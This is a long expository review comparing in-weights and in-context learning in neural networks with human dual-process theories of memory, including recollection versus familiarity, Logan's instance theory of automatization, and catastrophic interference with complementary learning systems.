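# Dual-process accounts of memory in humans and neural networks: using context versus using stored knowledge

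## What are the two processes, and what do fast and slow mean?

A dual-process account explains behaviour by two kinds of processing with different properties. In the study of memory, one kind uses knowledge built up through long experience, and the other uses information present in the current situation. Psychologists have proposed many such accounts of human thought and learning. Machine-learning researchers now make a similar distinction in artificial neural networks, between in-weights learning and in-context learning, and some have adopted both the idea and the labels from psychology.

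Suppose a learner sees the symbol ◊ a hundred times in training, each time with the answer 7. Then it gets the message "Here ◊ means 4. What does ◊ mean?" A person or a neural network could answer 7, from training, or 4, from the message, but for the network we can say fairly exactly where each answer comes from.

### Where each answer comes from

A neural network is a long calculation. Before a language network processes text, a program splits the text into tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or single symbols such as ◊. The network stores a list of numbers for each token, called the token's embedding. It combines and transforms these lists layer by layer to produce a probability for every possible answer.

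A network uses two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Weights are changed gradually by training and remain after the network has handled a question. Embeddings are weights, which is why Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024), in *Dual Process Learning*, call them purely in-weight representations. Activations are temporary values that the network computes while it handles one input. The context is the information supplied with the current question, in this case the words "Here ◊ means 4".

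Now take the hundred training rounds. The first time ◊ appears, the network might put a probability of 0.05 on the answer 7. The training procedure turns this into an error E, commonly the negative logarithm of the probability of the right answer, which here is about 3.0. It then works out how a small change in each weight w would alter the error, and moves every weight a little way in the direction that lowers it:

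new w = old w − η × ∂E/∂w

The learning rate, η, keeps each step small, so one step barely changes the answer. After many steps, the probability of 7 may be 0.95 and the error about 0.05. This process is called in-weights learning, because repeated changes to the weights enable the network to answer without help from the context. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, describe it as slow because it takes many examples.

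The message about 4 doesn't change the network's weights. The network computes activations from the token 4, and a mechanism called attention lets the calculation at the end of the message use them. If the message is deleted, the network returns to 7. Adapting through activations while the weights stay the same is called in-context learning. *Curriculum Effects and Compositionality Emerge with In-Context Learning in Neural Networks* (Russin, Pavlick and Frank, 2024) illustrates it with a list that pairs "strawberry" with "red" and "banana" with "yellow". Given "plum", a language model can often continue the pattern, though nobody trained it on that task. The paper compares these activations to working memory, the short-term store in which a person keeps a phone number in mind.

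The network computes P(answer | c, q; w), the probability of an answer given the context c, the question q and the weights w. In-weights learning changes w, whereas in-context learning leaves w fixed and the answer changes because c does. In-context learning still depends on the weights, because the network learned during training to treat "Here ◊ means 4" as a definition. The two processes differ in whether the particular answer, 7 or 4, is held in the weights or in the context.

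### Three tests

A correct answer alone does not show which process produced it. If the message had given 7 as the meaning of ◊, both processes would have led to the same reply. Researchers therefore write questions that only one process can answer, or questions to which the two processes would give different answers.

An in-context test asks about novel items, so the answer can be found only in the context. For example, the test might use symbols that were absent from the network's training and ask, "△ means 4, □ means 9. What does △ mean?" It needs two symbols because with only one, the network could pass by repeating the only number given. Chan and colleagues used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets. Their context contained four examples each of two characters left out of training, with the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random for every sequence. The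 network then had to label another image of one of the two characters. Guessing between the two labels gives 50% correct.

In an in-weights test, the learner must give the meaning of ◊ when the context covers only △ and □, so it can know the answer, 7, only from training. In Chan and colleagues' version, the context contained eight labelled characters but not the one being tested, and every character kept its training label. With about 1,600 possible labels, a guess would almost never be right. Both kinds of test also work on people. In *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026) trained 530 people, as well as transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on a rule-learning task. They then measured how well the learners applied the rule to new queries and how well they recalled past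 ones.

The original message about ◊ is a conflict test, a question on which context and training disagree. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, built one by swapping labels. If training had paired character X with 24 and character Y with 25, the context paired X with 25 and Y with 24, and the network was asked to label one of them. A score of 1 means that the network always followed the context, and 0 means that it always gave the trained label. Both labels appear in the context, so neither has an advantage just from being there. Anand and colleagues tested a similar conflict in grammar with sentences such as "The happy is dog", where "happy" is in a noun's position although the network learned it as an adjective in training.

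The same conflict can arise when language models answer factual questions. In one example from *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024), the prompt states that someone with the nonsense name Cxx1h lives in Kjheergg and asks where Cxx1h lives. The original model answered Kjheergg. After finetuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), the model answered Kxxh. The prompt gave three more nonsense names the same home. The finetuned model named a city other than Kjheergg for one of them and followed the prompt for the other two. The original model followed the prompt for all four names. So whether context or stored knowledge dominates can vary from item to item within a single model.

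A conflict test cannot replace the other two tests. A network that answers 4 may still have the 7 stored, and would produce it if the message were absent. A network that gives the trained label on a conflict test may also be unable to produce that label when the context doesn't contain it. By the end of training, Singh and colleagues' networks gave the trained label on the conflict test but hardly beat chance on the in-weights test. They could pick out the trained label only when it appeared somewhere in the context.

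### Quick to learn and quick to use

In the ◊ example, "fast" can describe learning or use. Speed of learning is how much exposure a learner needs before it can answer at all. Speed of use is how much time or computation each answer takes once the learner can give it. The learner needed a hundred exposures to learn the 7, but can now give it immediately. It needed only one exposure to answer 4, but it must have the message in front of it every time and may have to work out the answer.

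The best measurements of speed of use come from *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (Russin, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which studied transitive inference, the step from "A is taller than B" and "B is taller than C" to "A is taller than C". Forty people first learned one ordering of seven items with feedback. They then took an in-weights test on those items and an in-context test on new items whose relations were shown on the screen. Response times on the in-context test rose steeply with the distance between the two items in the ordering. Response times on the in-weights test were shorter and did not vary significantly with distance.

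One would expect this if people chain relations in one case and compare stored ranks in the other. Getting from A to D through A–B, B–C and C–D takes three links, and each further item adds another. Comparing two stored ranks takes one comparison, however far apart they are. Part of the overall gap in response time could be the time spent reading the relations on the screen, but reading alone does not easily explain why response time grows with distance.

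Language models behave much the same way. Russin and colleagues let models reason in writing before answering, and counted how many reasoning tokens each model needed to reach 90% of its best accuracy. For 18 of 19 models, questions about new relations in the context needed more tokens than questions about familiar facts, such as which of two countries has more people, and the number of tokens needed grew with distance.

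Still, speed of learning separates the two processes more reliably than speed of use does, because using the context can also be fast. In the original example, a transformer needs one pass through its layers to answer either 4 or 7, and the networks of Chan and colleagues needed only one pass for each of their two tests. A longer context adds computation because the network has to process every token in it, but the large increases come when the learner can't copy the answer from the context and has to put it together from several pieces.

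### Why the labels clash

The best-known labels are System 1 and System 2, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman uses in his book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. System 1 works automatically and quickly, with little or no effort, as when a mention of the capital of France brings "Paris" to mind. System 2 directs attention to effortful work, such as multiplying 17 by 24. The names are older than the book, and Kahneman (2003), in *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, credits them to Keith Stanovich and Richard West.

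Fast and slow here describe how quickly a process works when it is used. Kahneman's fast process, System 1, is slow to learn, since a skill becomes rapid and effortless only after prolonged practice. A chess master, for example, needs years of practice to be able to see a mate in three while walking past the board. *Universal Principles of Depicting Oneself across the Centuries*, an article on self-portraits, summarizes System 1 as very slow to learn new associations and fast to apply them.

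Theories of the hippocampus, a brain structure important for remembering single events, use "fast" and "slow" to describe learning. *Conjunctive Representations in Learning and Memory*, for instance, contrasts the hippocampus with the cortex, which slowly learns what many experiences have in common. Machine-learning researchers who borrow from this tradition treat the weights as the slow part. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) likens a language model's gradual training to the slow build-up of knowledge in the cortex, and the context to the fast system that takes in new information.

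Other recent papers use the terms the same way without referring to the brain. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) echoes Kahneman's title, but uses "fast" for adapting a language model through its text prompt and "slow" for adapting it through its weights. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) describes a system with "fast weights", which it updates while handling a test input, and slow weights, which it updates less often. This makes the two kinds of learning harder to distinguish, because the system stores what it learns from the current input in weights.

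| Origin of the label | "Fast" | "Slow" | What the label measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahneman | System 1: automatic answers, many from stored knowledge | System 2: effortful work, step by step | Speed of use |
| Theories of the hippocampus | Hippocampus: single events | Cortex: general regularities | Speed of learning |
| *Learning, Fast and Slow* | Text in the context | Weights | Speed of learning |
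| *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* | Weights updated during the test | Weights updated less often | Speed of learning |

Knowledge from long training is thus fast in the first row and slow in the other three. The two labels are compatible, and Smith and DeCoster (2000) built both speeds into one model in *Dual-Process Models in Social and Cognitive Psychology*. They assumed two memory systems, one that slowly learns general regularities and one that quickly records novel events. Their effortless mode of thinking produces quick answers by retrieving from the slow-learning system. Their effortful mode retrieves explicit rules from either system, so it isn't tied to the fast-learning system in the same way.

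That asymmetry is a reason not to match the labels too neatly. Anand and colleagues liken in-weights learning to System 1, and a strict form of in-context learning to System 2, but only "in loose analogy", and some of Kahneman's own examples don't fit it. People see the same shape as a letter among letters and as a number among numbers, which uses context but takes no effort. Searching one's memory to identify a strange sound uses stored knowledge, yet Kahneman counts it as System 2. In a talk in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Winter 2012 Bulletin*, he also gives automaticity, not speed, as the defining feature of fast thinking. A network that answers from its weights therefore resembles System 1 in one respect, because both take little effort to use after long practice, but it may not resemble System 1 in any other.

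### What the weights store

In-weights learning can store more than verbatim copies, although researchers often call it "memorising". Russin and colleagues open with the example that windmills are larger than toasters. Hardly anyone has made that comparison before, yet people know the answer without working it out. They have presumably stored something like a sense of how big each thing is, which they can use to make many other comparisons.

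Their experiments support this account. On the in-weights test, both people and networks were more accurate the further apart two items were in the ordering. This would be expected if they had stored approximate ranks, because distant ranks are harder to confuse, but not if they had stored a list of separate facts. The researchers also found a direction in the networks' internal representations that encoded an item's rank. Erasing it substantially reduced accuracy on the in-weights test but left answers that the networks reasoned out from the context largely intact.

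Even the Omniglot networks needed more than exact copies, since each character was drawn by 20 different people. The pairing of ◊ with 7 is an extreme case because it is arbitrary, and a learner can't infer anything about □ from it.

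## What have psychologists meant by two processes in memory?

Psychologists who study recognition ask whether a person has seen ◊ before, rather than what it means. People can answer in two ways. They may remember an occasion, such as reading the message in which ◊ meant 4, or the symbol may simply look familiar. For psychologists who study skill, the two processes are working out an answer and remembering it from last time. Accounts of both pairs are called dual-process theories.

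### The butcher on the bus

The standard illustration comes from *Recognizing* (Mandler, 1980). A passenger on a bus sees a man and is sure of having seen him before, but can't say where. The passenger searches memory, considering whether the man is someone from work, a film star or the milkman, and eventually remembers that he is the butcher from the supermarket.

Mandler used "familiarity" for the immediate sense of knowing the man and "retrieval" for the search that identifies him. Most later researchers call the second process "recollection", in which a person remembers something specific about an earlier event, such as where it happened or what else was there. Psychologists call these details the event's context. The person has to find this context in memory, whereas the message about ◊ is supplied with the question.

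In *Does the butcher-on-the-bus phenomenon require a dual-process explanation?*, Tunney, Mullett and colleagues describe the butcher as a rhetorical device or hypothetical phenomenon. Mandler also thought the case unusual, because familiarity and retrieval normally operate together. His evidence came from lists of words. In a 1969 experiment, he and two colleagues asked people to sort unrelated words into categories of their own choosing. Earlier work had shown that people who used more categories recalled more words. The number of categories had little to do with how well people recognised the words right after sorting, but it mattered a good deal five weeks later. Mandler argued that familiarity fades faster than the organisation people give to a list. After a few weeks, he thought, a word no longer looked familiar enough, so people had to find it through its category.

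He put the idea into a formula. Let F be the probability that a person calls an item old because it is familiar, and R the probability that retrieval leads to the same answer. If the two are independent, the probability of recognising the item is

R + (1 − R)F

A person either retrieves an item or, if that fails, may still find it familiar. In one test with pairs of words, people recognised the second word 93% of the time when it brought the first to mind. When it didn't, they recognised it 42% of the time, close to the 37% that Mandler had estimated for familiarity alone.

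Mandler also thought that familiarity was the faster of the two processes. In a 1974 experiment, the way people had organised a list affected their slow recognition responses but not their fast ones. He suggested that both processes start as soon as the item appears and that familiarity usually finishes first.

### Two instructions, two unknowns

An ordinary recognition test gives one number, the proportion of old items that people recognise, but the formula has two unknowns, recollection and familiarity. To estimate both, Larry Jacoby introduced the process-dissociation procedure in 1991. It uses one test on which recollection and familiarity lead to the same answer and another on which they lead to opposite answers.

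Balota (2026), in *Attention, memory and consciousness*, traces the idea to Jacoby's earlier work with Vera Woloshyn and Colleen Kelley on fame. The experimenters had participants read aloud 40 nonfamous names, such as Sebastian Weisdorf, and told them that none were famous. Later, participants had to pick out famous names from a longer list. Those who had read the names with full attention were less likely to call Weisdorf famous than to call a new nonfamous name famous, while those who had listened for certain digits as they read were more likely to call Weisdorf famous than a new name. The name had become familiar to both groups, but participants needed recollection to know why it was familiar.

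The procedure is easiest to follow in the version that Jacoby's student Andrew Yonelinas used. In Yonelinas (1994), in *Receiver-Operating Characteristics in Recognition Memory*, people studied two lists of words, one after the other, and knew that no word was in both. Take a word from List 1. If the question is "Was this word in List 1?", recollection and familiarity both favour yes. This is the inclusion condition, and the probability of a yes is Mandler's formula again:

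I = R + (1 − R)F

If the question is "Was this word in List 2?", familiarity still favours yes, but a person who recollects seeing the word in List 1 will say no. This is the exclusion condition. People now wrongly say yes only when the word is familiar and they fail to recollect it:

E = (1 − R)F

The two right-hand sides differ only by R, so

R = I − E

and, from the second equation,

F = E / (1 − R)

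Suppose people say yes to 80% of the List 1 words under inclusion and to 30% under exclusion. Then R = 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50. They recollect half of the words, and under exclusion they say yes to 30 out of every 50 of the rest, so F = 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60. The exclusion score of 0.30 understates familiarity because people reject the words they recollect, whether or not those words are also familiar.

All of this assumes that recollection and familiarity are independent, so that a word someone recollects is exactly as likely to be familiar as a word they don't. The two scores can't confirm this. *A meta-analysis of event-related potential correlates of recognition memory* lists two alternatives. If every recollected word is also familiar, F is the inclusion score, 0.80. If a word can be recollected or familiar but never both, F is the exclusion score, 0.30. R is 0.50 in all three cases, but F depends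 on the assumption as well as the data. The meta-analysis describes the never-both version as incompatible with the weight of the evidence. Without it, F in this example could still be anywhere from 0.60, the value under independence, to 0.80.

Jacoby's main argument for independence was that one estimate often changes while the other does not. In one of the 1991 experiments, people read some words, solved anagrams to get others, and then heard a further set. Under inclusion they were to accept all of these words, and under exclusion only the ones they had heard. Comparing this experiment with two companion experiments, he found that dividing people's attention lowered recollection a great deal but hardly changed familiarity. Balota also cites a review of 20 studies, by Jacoby and colleagues, which found an average effect of 0.24 on estimates of recollection and 0.002 on estimates of familiarity.

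Tim Curran and Douglas Hintzman weren't persuaded. They found that estimates of recollection and familiarity were correlated, and in one study, giving people longer to study the words raised recollection but seemed to lower familiarity. It would be odd if studying a word for longer made it less familiar. Another explanation is that some words are harder than others for both processes. As study time increases, people recollect more of the easy words, so the words left for estimating familiarity are increasingly the hard ones.

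Jacoby (1998), in *Invariance in Automatic Influences of Memory*, attributed Curran and Hintzman's result to their instructions instead. He argued that people completing word fragments had written down the first word that came to mind and only then checked whether they recognised it. With Curran and Hintzman's instructions he got the same result, but with instructions that discouraged this kind of checking, the results were consistent with independence. This is a reasonable reply, but it means the estimates can be trusted only when people use the strategy the equations assume, and an experimenter can't see which strategy they use. *Some Problems With the Process-Dissociation Approach to Memory* raises another difficulty for the claim that familiarity is automatic. In one of its experiments, estimates of familiarity changed with the mix of items on the tests and with whether people took the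 tests under full or divided attention.

### What confidence adds

Yonelinas (2001) points out that dual-process theorists don't all draw the distinction in the same way. In his own version, familiarity comes in degrees, whereas recollection either succeeds or fails, and when it succeeds the person is very confident. Mandler's formula doesn't depend on this claim. The claim can be tested without a second set of instructions, because it affects how confidence should vary.

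In a typical experiment, people rate each word on a six-point scale from "sure it was new" to "sure it was old". The researcher first works out the proportion of old words that got the most confident "old" rating (hits) and the proportion of new words that did (false alarms). Including the next rating down gives a second pair of proportions, and so on. Plotting hits against false alarms gives a curve called a receiver-operating characteristic, or ROC.

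Signal detection theory predicts the shape of this curve if people judge by familiarity alone. The familiarity of new words follows a bell curve, and studying words shifts the whole bell curve upwards by a distance d′. People say "old" to any word whose familiarity is above a cut-off, which is lower for less confident answers. If the researcher converts both proportions to standard-deviation units (z scores), the ROC becomes a straight line with a slope of 1, however large d′ is.

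Measured slopes are usually below 1. Yonelinas cites several experiments with slopes of about 0.7 or 0.8, and one in which the slope was only 0.3 for words tested immediately after study. He explained the lower slopes by adding recollection, which produces confident hits and no false alarms. In one of his hypothetical cases, d′ = 0.42 and R = 0.33. At a strict cut-off that lets through 10% of new words, familiarity alone would accept 19% of old words, and recollection raises that to 46%. At a loose cut-off that lets through half of the new words, recollection raises hits only from 66% to 77%. Recollection therefore raises the curve most at the strict end, which reduces the slope to 0.79. With R = 0.67, the slope is 0.58.

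If recollection and familiarity rise together, however, the slope need not change. Yonelinas tested both predictions. In two experiments, shortening the study list raised his process-dissociation estimate of recollection but left familiarity about the same, and the slope fell. In a third, giving people longer to study raised both estimates, and the slope stayed the same. Together, the two methods give better evidence than either alone, because the inclusion and exclusion scores don't force the confidence curves to have these slopes.

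### Could it be one process after all?

The psychologist John Dunn, among others, has defended a single-process account, in which every item has one value on a scale of memory strength. On this account, what people describe as recollection is just very strong memory. Studying words makes them stronger on average, but it helps some more than others, so the strengths of old words are also more spread out than those of new words. If the spread is 1.25 times as large for old words as for new ones, the slope is 1/1.25, or 0.8.

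Few models fit the shape of the curve better than the unequal-spread model. Yonelinas conceded that it gives a straight line in z scores where his own model gives a slight U, and that telling them apart is quite difficult in practice. He objected that the spread is an extra number added to fit the data, with no explanation of why a shorter list should change it when longer study doesn't. Single-process models also have more trouble with tests of which list a word was in or what it was paired with, because even a very strong memory for a word doesn't identify its partner.

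John Wixted's version is a compromise between the two. It keeps recollection and familiarity but lets recollection vary in degree, since a person may remember a lot about an event or only a little. The two signals add up to a single strength, and people judge from the total whether an item is old. Low confidence therefore no longer rules out recollection. Someone who dimly recalls where a word appeared might give it a middling confidence rating, which Yonelinas's method would tend to count as familiarity.

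Evidence also comes from patients with amnesia. In experiments Mandler discussed, patients saw a word such as "table" in a list and later did poorly at recognising it. But when shown "ta" and asked to complete it, they produced "table" at least as often as healthy people did. In another study, patients were much worse than healthy people at judging whether they had seen something 10 minutes or 24 hours earlier. Mandler concluded that amnesia mainly damages retrieval and may leave familiarity intact.

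Yonelinas expected to find the same when he began testing patients in the 1990s, but patients with extensive damage to the hippocampus and the tissue around it had deficits in both processes, though the deficit in recollection was worse (*Unpacking the Medial Temporal Lobe*, Yonelinas, 2025). He and his colleagues then tested people whose brains had lost oxygen during a cardiac arrest, which they expected to have damaged mainly the hippocampus. These patients had a deficit only in recollection. They couldn't have brain scans because they had pacemakers, so nobody could confirm where the damage was, but later studies of patients with more selective damage found the same pattern.

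A patient known as NB showed the opposite pattern. Surgeons treating her epilepsy had removed part of the cortex next to the hippocampus but left the hippocampus intact, and she had trouble with familiarity but not with recollection. This is hard to explain with a single scale of strength, because an injury that weakens memory might well wipe out the strongest memories first, but should not spare them while damaging weaker ones. The objection that the estimates come from a disputed model is also weaker here, because the researchers used several methods with different assumptions, including one that forced NB to answer before recollection had time to finish.

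Recent reviews mostly favour two processes. Yonelinas, Ramey and Riddell (2022), in *Recognition Memory*, conclude that the two are functionally and neurally separable. Yonelinas's 2025 article is more cautious about anatomy and rejects any one-to-one match between processes and brain regions. Wixted and Squire (2010), in *The role of the human hippocampus in familiarity-based and recollection-based recognition memory*, also examine how far each process depends on the hippocampus. Yonelinas is the theory's best-known advocate, which matters when weighing the two reviews he wrote or co-wrote. Balota, who admires Jacoby's work, still describes the assumptions behind process dissociation as strong and controversial. The case for two kinds of information, one about the item and one about the event, looks fairly solid, but the case that recollection is all-or-none is much weaker. The exact values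 of R and F depend on either that assumption or the assumption that the two processes are independent.

### Logan's race

Research on skill began with a different observation, that practice can make a slow task effortless. In 1977 Richard Shiffrin and Walter Schneider had people search displays for target characters. When an item could be a target on one trial and a distractor on the next, each extra item in the display added to the search time. When targets were never distractors, people who had practiced for hundreds of trials searched four items as quickly as two. Shiffrin and Schneider called the first kind of search controlled processing, which needs attention and has limited capacity, and the second automatic processing.

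They also swapped the two sets, so that the old distractors became the targets. Performance dropped to where it had been in the first session, which showed that people had learned something about those particular letters rather than becoming better at searching in general.

Many psychologists described automatic processing as a gradual withdrawal of attention. Logan (1988), in *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization*, argued that attention becomes unnecessary because people learn the answers. A child who adds by counting on her fingers has a slow method that always works. Each time she solves 4 + 3, she also stores a separate memory of that problem and its solution, which Logan calls an instance. The next time the problem comes up, counting and the retrieval of every stored instance start at once, and whichever finishes first supplies the response. In Logan's terms, performance is automatic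 when the answer comes from memory. Neither counting nor the retrieval of any one instance speeds up with practice, but the child answers faster because the fastest retrieval tends to finish sooner when more instances are stored.

Why should this produce the learning curves that psychologists actually see, with large gains at first and small ones later? Let S(t) be the probability that retrieving one instance takes longer than time t. With N instances, the fastest takes longer than t only if all of them do. If their times are independent, the probability of that is S(t) multiplied by itself N times:

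S(t)ᴺ

Logan worked this through for the Weibull distribution, a flexible family of curves that includes some shaped much like real response times:

S(t) = exp[−(t/a)ᵏ]

Here a sets the typical time and k sets the shape of the curve. Raising the expression to the power N puts an N in front of (t/a)ᵏ, and the N can be absorbed into a:

S(t)ᴺ = exp[−N(t/a)ᵏ] = exp[−(t / (a × N^(−1/k)))ᵏ]

This is the original distribution with every time multiplied by N^(−1/k). If k is 2 and one instance takes 800 milliseconds on average, the fastest of 4 takes 400, the fastest of 16 takes 200, and the fastest of 64 takes 100. The first three extra instances save as much time as any number of later ones could. Once there are many instances, the fastest is already close to the limit, so another seldom beats it.

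Logan showed that the result holds for a much wider class of distributions once N is large. Adding the time it takes to see the problem and press a key gives the usual form of the power law of practice:

response time = A + B × N^(−c)

where A is the limit that practice can't get below, B is the amount of time there is to save, and c is the rate of learning. Other theories of skill also led to a curve like this for average times. Logan's had an extra consequence. Since the whole distribution shrinks by one factor, the standard deviation of people's response times should fall as well, and with the same exponent c.

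The slow method often wins the race at first, which complicates the early part of the curve. Logan simulated the race with a range of plausible speeds and found that the power law still fit well enough. The slow method won 21% of the time after 16 encounters with a problem and 16% after 32.

### Learning to add letters

To study how people shift from working out answers to remembering them, Logan needed a task that adults hadn't already memorised. He used alphabet arithmetic, in which people judge whether equations such as A + 2 = C are true. Beginners count through the alphabet, so their response times typically rise by 400 to 500 milliseconds with each additional step. The rest of the task takes about a second.

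People practised 80 problems, which paired ten letters from one half of the alphabet with the numbers 2 to 5. Each equation had a true and a false version, and people saw each problem 72 times over 12 sessions. By the last session, the size of the number hardly affected how long they took. Then Logan and his colleague Stuart Klapp switched them to the other half of the alphabet, and each step of counting again added about 400 milliseconds. After thousands of trials, people were not noticeably better at counting through letters they hadn't practised.

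This pattern resembles what Russin and colleagues found with transitive inference, where response times grew with distance for new relations but did not grow significantly for stored ones. In alphabet arithmetic, the same people moved from one pattern to the other on the same problems.

For the numbers 2, 3 and 4, power curves fitted the data reasonably well, and the averages and standard deviations could share an exponent, as Logan had predicted. The curves fitted badly for 5, because people suddenly started improving faster at around the 24th presentation. Many of them said they had begun memorising the 5s on purpose because those were the hardest. Logan had done the same when he tried the task himself, using his own initials to remember G + 5 = L. Fitting separate curves before and after the change reduced the curves' typical error for true equations from 206 to 90 milliseconds. These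 results are consistent with the general idea that people move from counting to memory, but not with the strict version in which retrieval stays the same throughout.

Timothy Rickard later found a more serious difficulty in two experiments with invented arithmetic. People had switched completely from calculating to remembering by about the 60th exposure to each problem. Across all trials, neither the averages nor the standard deviations followed the power law, but the law did hold within the calculated trials and within the remembered ones. Rickard concluded that the results did not support Logan's theory, and proposed a separate power curve for each strategy.

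The claim that people store answers to particular problems has held up better than the mathematics of the race. Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1997) describe an experiment by Mitchell Rabinowitz and Noah Goldberg in which people practised a few problems such as D + 3 = ?, where the answer is G. The same people were also quick when tested in the reverse direction. Practice at counting forwards wouldn't obviously help with that, but a stored link between D, 3 and G would.

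Whether each encounter leaves its own separate memory is harder to establish. In another of Logan's experiments, some people answered the same question every time a string of letters appeared, such as whether it was a word. Others alternated between that question and whether the string could be pronounced. Among those who started with the word question, alternating reduced the benefit of practice. Yet these people were just as accurate at estimating how often they had seen each string. They seem to have kept a record of encounters that did little to speed up their answers. Logan admitted that a theory with both separate records and a general strength for each item could also explain this, though he thought it more complicated.

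### Slow memories and fast ones

Logan's theory also helps explain why people are often bad at remembering what they do automatically. A driver may pull away from a traffic light, change gear and not remember doing so. Logan thought that the driver stores the event as usual but has trouble finding it later among thousands like it. He compared recollecting one event to finding a particular tree in a forest, which gets harder as the forest grows, whereas a skilled response only requires finding the forest. He gave the example that people recognise a rare word as having been on a list more easily than a common one, because they have fewer other encounters to confuse it with. They are quicker, though, to judge that a common word is a word, because any of those encounters is enough.

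In Logan's theory, then, retrieval from memory is the fast process and calculation is the slow one, whereas in recognition the slow process is itself a kind of retrieval. *Thinking, Fast and Slow* has encouraged people to match these pairs, and *The cognitive neuropsychology of recollection* (2023) maps familiarity onto fast intuition and recollection onto slower deliberation. That is reasonable in terms of speed, but it groups recollection, which brings back a past event, with counting through the alphabet, which needn't involve any particular event.

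A person can give the practised answer to ◊ without remembering any of the practice. The same person may also be able to recollect the message about ◊, including where it appeared and what else it said. The recollection includes far more context but takes longer to use. Mandler and Jacoby distinguished two ways of knowing that something has happened before, while Logan distinguished remembering an answer from working it out.

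## Why would a learner need both fast and slow learning?

A child who knows that 1 + 3 is 4 doesn't forget it on learning that 2 + 3 is 5, but a neural network can. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on the sums that include a 1, up to 9 + 1, until it got them all right. Then they stopped showing it those sums and trained it on the sums that include a 2. According to French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, the network's score on the first sums fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of the new training, and was 1% after ten rounds and 0% after 15.

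McCloskey and Cohen used the term catastrophic interference for what happens when new learning overwrites the weights that held a network's earlier learning. People forget too, but less abruptly. In a 1959 experiment, people learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, 1995) compares their results with those of McCloskey and Cohen's network on a similar task. People could still recall more than half of the first list after their learning of the second had levelled off. The network had lost virtually all of the first list before it got anything on the second right.

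### Why new sums erase old ones

The network had 28 input units, 50 hidden units and 24 output units. Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989) explain in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?* that three neighbouring input units represented each digit, and that consecutive digits shared two of their three units. Each sum turned on seven input units, three for each digit and one for the plus sign. The inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 3 were therefore almost the same, with six of the seven units in common.

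A simplified network with no hidden layer is enough to show the problem. Take the output unit that should be on for the answer 4 and off for the answer 5, and let its activity be the sum of the weights from the active inputs. Suppose it starts at 0.9 for both sums. To get 2 + 3 right, training has to bring it down to 0.1, and the training procedure spreads that drop of 0.8 equally over seven weights. Six of those weights also contribute to 1 + 3, so the unit's activity for 1 + 3 falls by six sevenths of 0.8, to about 0.21. For this simplified network,

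change in old answer = change in new answer × (shared active units / active units)

If the two sums shared no units, learning one would leave the other alone.

If training alternates between the two sums, 2 + 3 lowers the six shared weights and 1 + 3 raises them again, so these changes mostly cancel. But the weight from the input unique to 1 + 3 keeps rising, and the weight from the input unique to 2 + 3 keeps falling. Eventually those two weights account for the whole difference in output between the sums, and both answers are right. This is why interleaving, or mixing old examples with new ones, prevents the loss. McCloskey and Cohen's network learned addition without trouble when all the sums were available throughout training.

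Hetherington and Seidenberg repeated the experiment and got the same collapse, from 16 correct sums to an average of 2.8 within five rounds. They doubted that it mattered much for human learning, because children don't learn in such strict blocks. They also tested whether the network had really forgotten the ones. After 40 rounds on the twos, they trained it on the ones again, mixed with sums that include a 3, and its score on the ones rose from 12.5% to 86.3% in three rounds. Over the first five rounds, however, the network did about as well on the threes, which were new. Over 25 rounds it made clearly fewer errors on the ones, so some trace of them had survived, though a smaller one than the quick recovery suggests. French adds that researchers later found cases of deeper forgetting.

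Another option is to reduce the overlap. French had tried this by training networks so that only a few hidden units were active for each item, which reduced forgetting as long as there weren't too many items. But networks also generalise through this overlap. McClelland and colleagues illustrate this with a network that David Rumelhart had designed to learn facts about plants and animals, such as that a robin can fly. After 500 passes through the facts, the network's internal patterns for the robin and the canary were similar to each other but quite unlike the pattern for the oak. When the network then learned that a sparrow is a bird, it also answered other questions about sparrows correctly, without being trained on them, wherever the answer was the same for robins and canaries. With completely separate units for each animal, it would have had to learn every fact about sparrows from scratch.

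### Two systems and a penguin

In the same article, McClelland and colleagues set out the theory of complementary learning systems, which divides learning between two parts of the brain. The neocortex, the brain's large outer layer, learns slowly and uses overlapping patterns to capture what many experiences have in common. The hippocampus learns quickly and keeps experiences separate.

Why should the neocortex learn slowly? Let w be an estimate of how likely a bird is to fly, and let x be 1 for each bird that flies and 0 for each bird that doesn't. After every bird, the learner adjusts the estimate:

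w ← w + ε(x − w)

If the learning rate ε is 1, w always equals the value for the latest bird, so a single penguin takes it from 1 to 0, whereas if ε is 0.1, the same penguin takes it only to 0.9. In the long run, a rate of 0.1 makes the estimate about as precise as a plain average of 19 birds, and a rate of 0.01 makes it about as precise as an average of 199. Slow learning also helps in networks with several layers, because the best change to one weight depends on the values of the others, and large simultaneous changes can undo each other's effects.

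The researchers then taught Rumelhart's network about penguins, which are birds but swim and can't fly. In one version, they presented only the penguin facts, over and over. The network learned them quickly, but it came to treat all animals, and to a lesser extent plants, as things that swim and don't fly. Its answers about fish got slightly better, since fish do swim, but its answers about other birds got much worse. In the other version, they mixed the penguin facts with the original ones. The network needed to see the penguin more times to learn about it, but it kept nearly everything else it had learned.

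Old experiences don't always recur when an animal learns something new, and an animal has to learn some things immediately. Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland (2016), in *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?*, give the example of an animal that meets a lion at a watering hole. It should avoid the place after that one encounter. But learning this quickly through large weight changes in the neocortex could damage what the animal knows about harmless species, just as learning about the penguin damaged the network's knowledge of birds.

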